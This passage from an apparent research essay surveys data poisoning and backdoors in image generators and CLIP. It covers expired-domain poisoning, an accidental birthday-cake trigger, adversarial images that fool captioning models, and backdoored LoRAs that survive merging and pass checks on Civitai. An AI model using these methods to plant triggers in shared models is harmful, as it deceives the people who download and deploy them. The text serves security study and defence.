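Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks. For these checks, the dataset lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, and the downloading software rejects any file that does not match. According to the paper's table, LAION-5B has fingerprints only for the text of its links and captions, which do not protect the images. By the team's figures, a strict check would have rejected at least 45 percent of LAION-400M within a year of release, nearly all of it because of harmless changes such as resizing.

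No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the measurement, but *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) provides a partial update. Huang, Erfani and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of CC-3M's 3.3 million pairs because so many links had expired. Most of the missing million were probably deleted pages on live websites, since only about 1 percent of CC-3M was on expired domains in 2022. Buying expired domains would not give an attacker control of those deleted pages.

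### A trigger that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues (not the Huang team that attacked personalisation tools) trained a CLIP model on those 2.3 million pairs and looked for images with unusual vectors. A simple version of their score is

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ images nearest to image $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A score well above 1 means that $q$ is more isolated than its neighbours are. The software compares images in random batches of about a thousand. When one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a batch rarely contains two of them, so a poisoned image has only clean neighbours and looks isolated. In this kind of test, a small amount of poison can therefore be easier to spot than a large amount.

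The team then used a refined version of the score and examined the highest-scoring images by hand. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Another 798 were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These 798 pictures made up about 0.03 percent of the data, more than the 0.01 percent that is enough for some deliberate attacks on CLIP.

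To test whether models had learned this as a trigger, the researchers used software to search for an image pattern that would produce the birthday-cake response. Adding the pattern to ordinary test photographs produced that response 92 percent of the time on their own model and 99 percent on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Such software can sometimes find a working pattern for an ordinary caption too, so a comparison with ordinary captions would make the result stronger. The public model was trained on Conceptual 12M instead of CC-3M, and the main text gives the number of cake pictures only for CC-3M.

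This trigger is a pattern in a picture, whereas a generator's trigger is a word in a prompt. The closest equivalent in captions may be a much-copied line such as "Pointwise: Reliable CFD meshing", the engineering-software caption in LAION-2B-en. If most copies accompany the same picture, a generator may have learned to draw that picture whenever a prompt contains "Pointwise". This would be hard to distinguish from ordinary learning of names, such as learning to draw a shoe for "Omnispeed". "Pointwise" would behave like a backdoor only if it replaced other things in the prompt, so that "a Pointwise bicycle" produced the engineering picture and no bicycle.

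### What machine-written captions do to rare words

Many newer generators are trained without most of these web captions. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed the documentation of 13 generators. For three, it gave no concrete information about training data. Of the other ten, all eight released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions from a vision-language model. The images can still come from the same sources. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026), for example, describes training on pictures from LAION and other collections, with new captions of about 200 tokens each.

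Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) provide the best public evidence of how recaptioning changes vocabulary, in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* They had a vision-language model describe about 1.3 billion web images, giving it only each picture and a request for a detailed caption. In the examples they print, the new captions drop rare names. "Western Kingbird" became a small, grey and yellow bird, and "Moyie BC railway" became a yellow train beside some water.

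Yet Li and colleagues report that the new captions have a "considerably richer vocabulary", with 82.86 percent of the words in the two sets combined. This figure probably reflects length alone. The new captions average 49.43 words and the originals 10.22, so the new captions' share of all the text is

$$\frac{49.43}{49.43 + 10.22} \approx 0.829,$$

which matches the reported figure almost exactly. If the researchers counted every occurrence of every word, the 82.86 percent doesn't show how many different words the new captions contain, let alone how many rare ones. The two words they give as examples of the greater variety are "white" and "background".

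Some of the added detail is also wrong. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the share of details that were not invented was 43.6 percentage points higher in captions from its own captioning model than in Li and colleagues' captions for the same images. An invented detail is usually an ordinary word that doesn't match the image, so it would add noise to common words without replacing the lost names.

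Rare strings can survive if they are written in the picture. In Li and colleagues' examples, the model copied a recipe website's address from a watermark and the engraved words from a motorcycle charm. Some developers want this. JoyAI-Image, a generator from the Chinese retailer JD, uses captions that take account of text in the image, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*. Zeng and colleagues crop each image to its centre before captioning it, so that the caption doesn't mention things missing from the training picture. This would also remove many watermarks.

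Developers also have reasons to keep some of the original captions. Li and colleagues trained CLIP models on different mixtures of original and machine-written captions. The models' accuracy at recognising everyday objects was 36 percent with only machine-written captions, 58 percent when a tenth of the captions were originals, and 70 percent with only originals. An even mixture worked best for finding the right picture for a description. These results are for CLIP rather than an image generator, but many generators use a CLIP text encoder.

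Mixing original captions with other captions weakens a planted word without removing it. If training uses the original caption with probability $m$, then $k$ poisoned captions appear about $mk$ times in each pass through the data. With 250 captions containing "varnook" and $m = 0.1$, the word appears about 25 times per pass. Unpoisoned uses of a word fall in the same proportion, so the poisoned share stays the same, but 25 examples may be too few for the model to learn anything.

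A generator trained only on machine-written captions may still have components that learned from alt text. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes a model that reads images and text, whose image encoder first learns from the original alt text and whose later stages use new captions. Training the encoder on new captions too produced slightly better results, which gives developers a reason to drop alt text there as well.

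### How this changes the two routes

Machine captioning blocks the simplest attack by an outsider who publishes poisoned pages. It replaces the alt text "a varnook bicycle on a beach" on a teapot picture with something like "a blue teapot on a wooden table". Wu and colleagues make this point about mismatched captions in general. Nightshade's altered images still work, because the captioning model describes them correctly and the harmful change is in the picture.

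The outsider can instead try to fool the captioning model. Wu and colleagues made small changes to images so that a picture of a statue, for instance, received a caption about a cat. This succeeded at least 70 percent of the time on every open captioning model they tested, and more than 73 percent of the time on commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Three generators trained on such pairs drew the wrong object for 94 to 99 percent of the affected prompts. Simple image processing before captioning stopped most of the altered images, but the team could make changes that survived it. A stronger cleaning method worked better but also made the captions worse.

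These attacks changed the meaning of everyday words rather than planting an invented one. Making the captioning model write "varnook" might be harder, since the word is not in its normal vocabulary. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) got captioning models to write chosen captions, including slang, by altering about 1 percent of each image, but did not train a generator on the results.

Machine captioning can also give buyers of expired domains influence over captions. Previously, a buyer controlled the picture but not its caption. If the developer replaces the old caption with one generated from the picture, the buyer influences the caption as well.

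None of this affects an attacker who shares a finished model, because that attacker writes the training captions. As web captions become less useful to attackers, shared models may become the more likely place to find a rare-word backdoor.

### The scale of model sharing

The figure of more than 70 percent LoRAs (7,111 of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints) comes from Hugging Face's June 2026 blog post *Beyond LoRA*. The sample came from an outside site that the post does not name, so the figure doesn't describe Hugging Face's own library. That library has about 90,000 image-generation models, according to KDnuggets' *best free image generators on hugging face right now*.

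*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger number for Civitai, a site where people make and exchange image models. According to the computing company Runpod, Civitai users trained 868,069 LoRAs in a month. Many of those were presumably private experiments. Popular LoRAs are downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times, and users often merge several and upload the result as a new one.

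Unusual words are normal on these sites. Each add-on on Civitai comes with one or more activation words that the user types to get the new character or style, and some makers choose strings with no other meaning. An auditor who finds that an add-on reacts strongly to "varnook" may have found only an advertised activation word, but a strong reaction to a word the maker did not list is suspicious.

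Chen and colleagues tested their own poisoned add-ons on Civitai and on LibLib, a similar platform. The backdoors worked nearly every time, survived more than five rounds of merging, and passed the platforms' checks. The platforms check preview images, descriptions and copies of popular models, but they lack tools to look for hidden functions in the weights. The tests show that an attacker could distribute a backdoor this way, but they are not evidence that anyone has. The team reported the problem to the companies.

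### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

The false-alarm test in *TokenScanner* is the closest thing to a survey of real add-ons. It scanned 840 public LoRAs, which the researchers only assumed to be harmless, and flagged 92. The threshold flags roughly a tenth of harmless add-ons, so about 84 false alarms would be expected even if none of the files had a backdoor. The result therefore does not suggest that real backdoors are common, but a few of the files could still contain them, and the paper does not report any follow-up tests on the flagged files.

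Few people have looked for this kind of poisoning elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues searched for one kind of tampering, in data up to 2022, and Huang and colleagues searched for odd images rather than odd words. Outsiders cannot inspect the captions used to train most commercial image generators. Few people would ever type a well-chosen trigger, and a user who did so by accident would see one wrong picture, which they might take for one of the generator's frequent mistakes.

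Suppose each attack has a 5 percent chance of being discovered and made public. The probability that $n$ independent attacks all stay unknown is then $0.95^n$. This is about 60 percent for ten attacks, so ten could easily exist without a single report, and about 5 percent for sixty. The assumed chance of discovery is only a guess. If it is actually 0.5 percent, 600 attacks would have about a 5 percent probability of all staying unknown.
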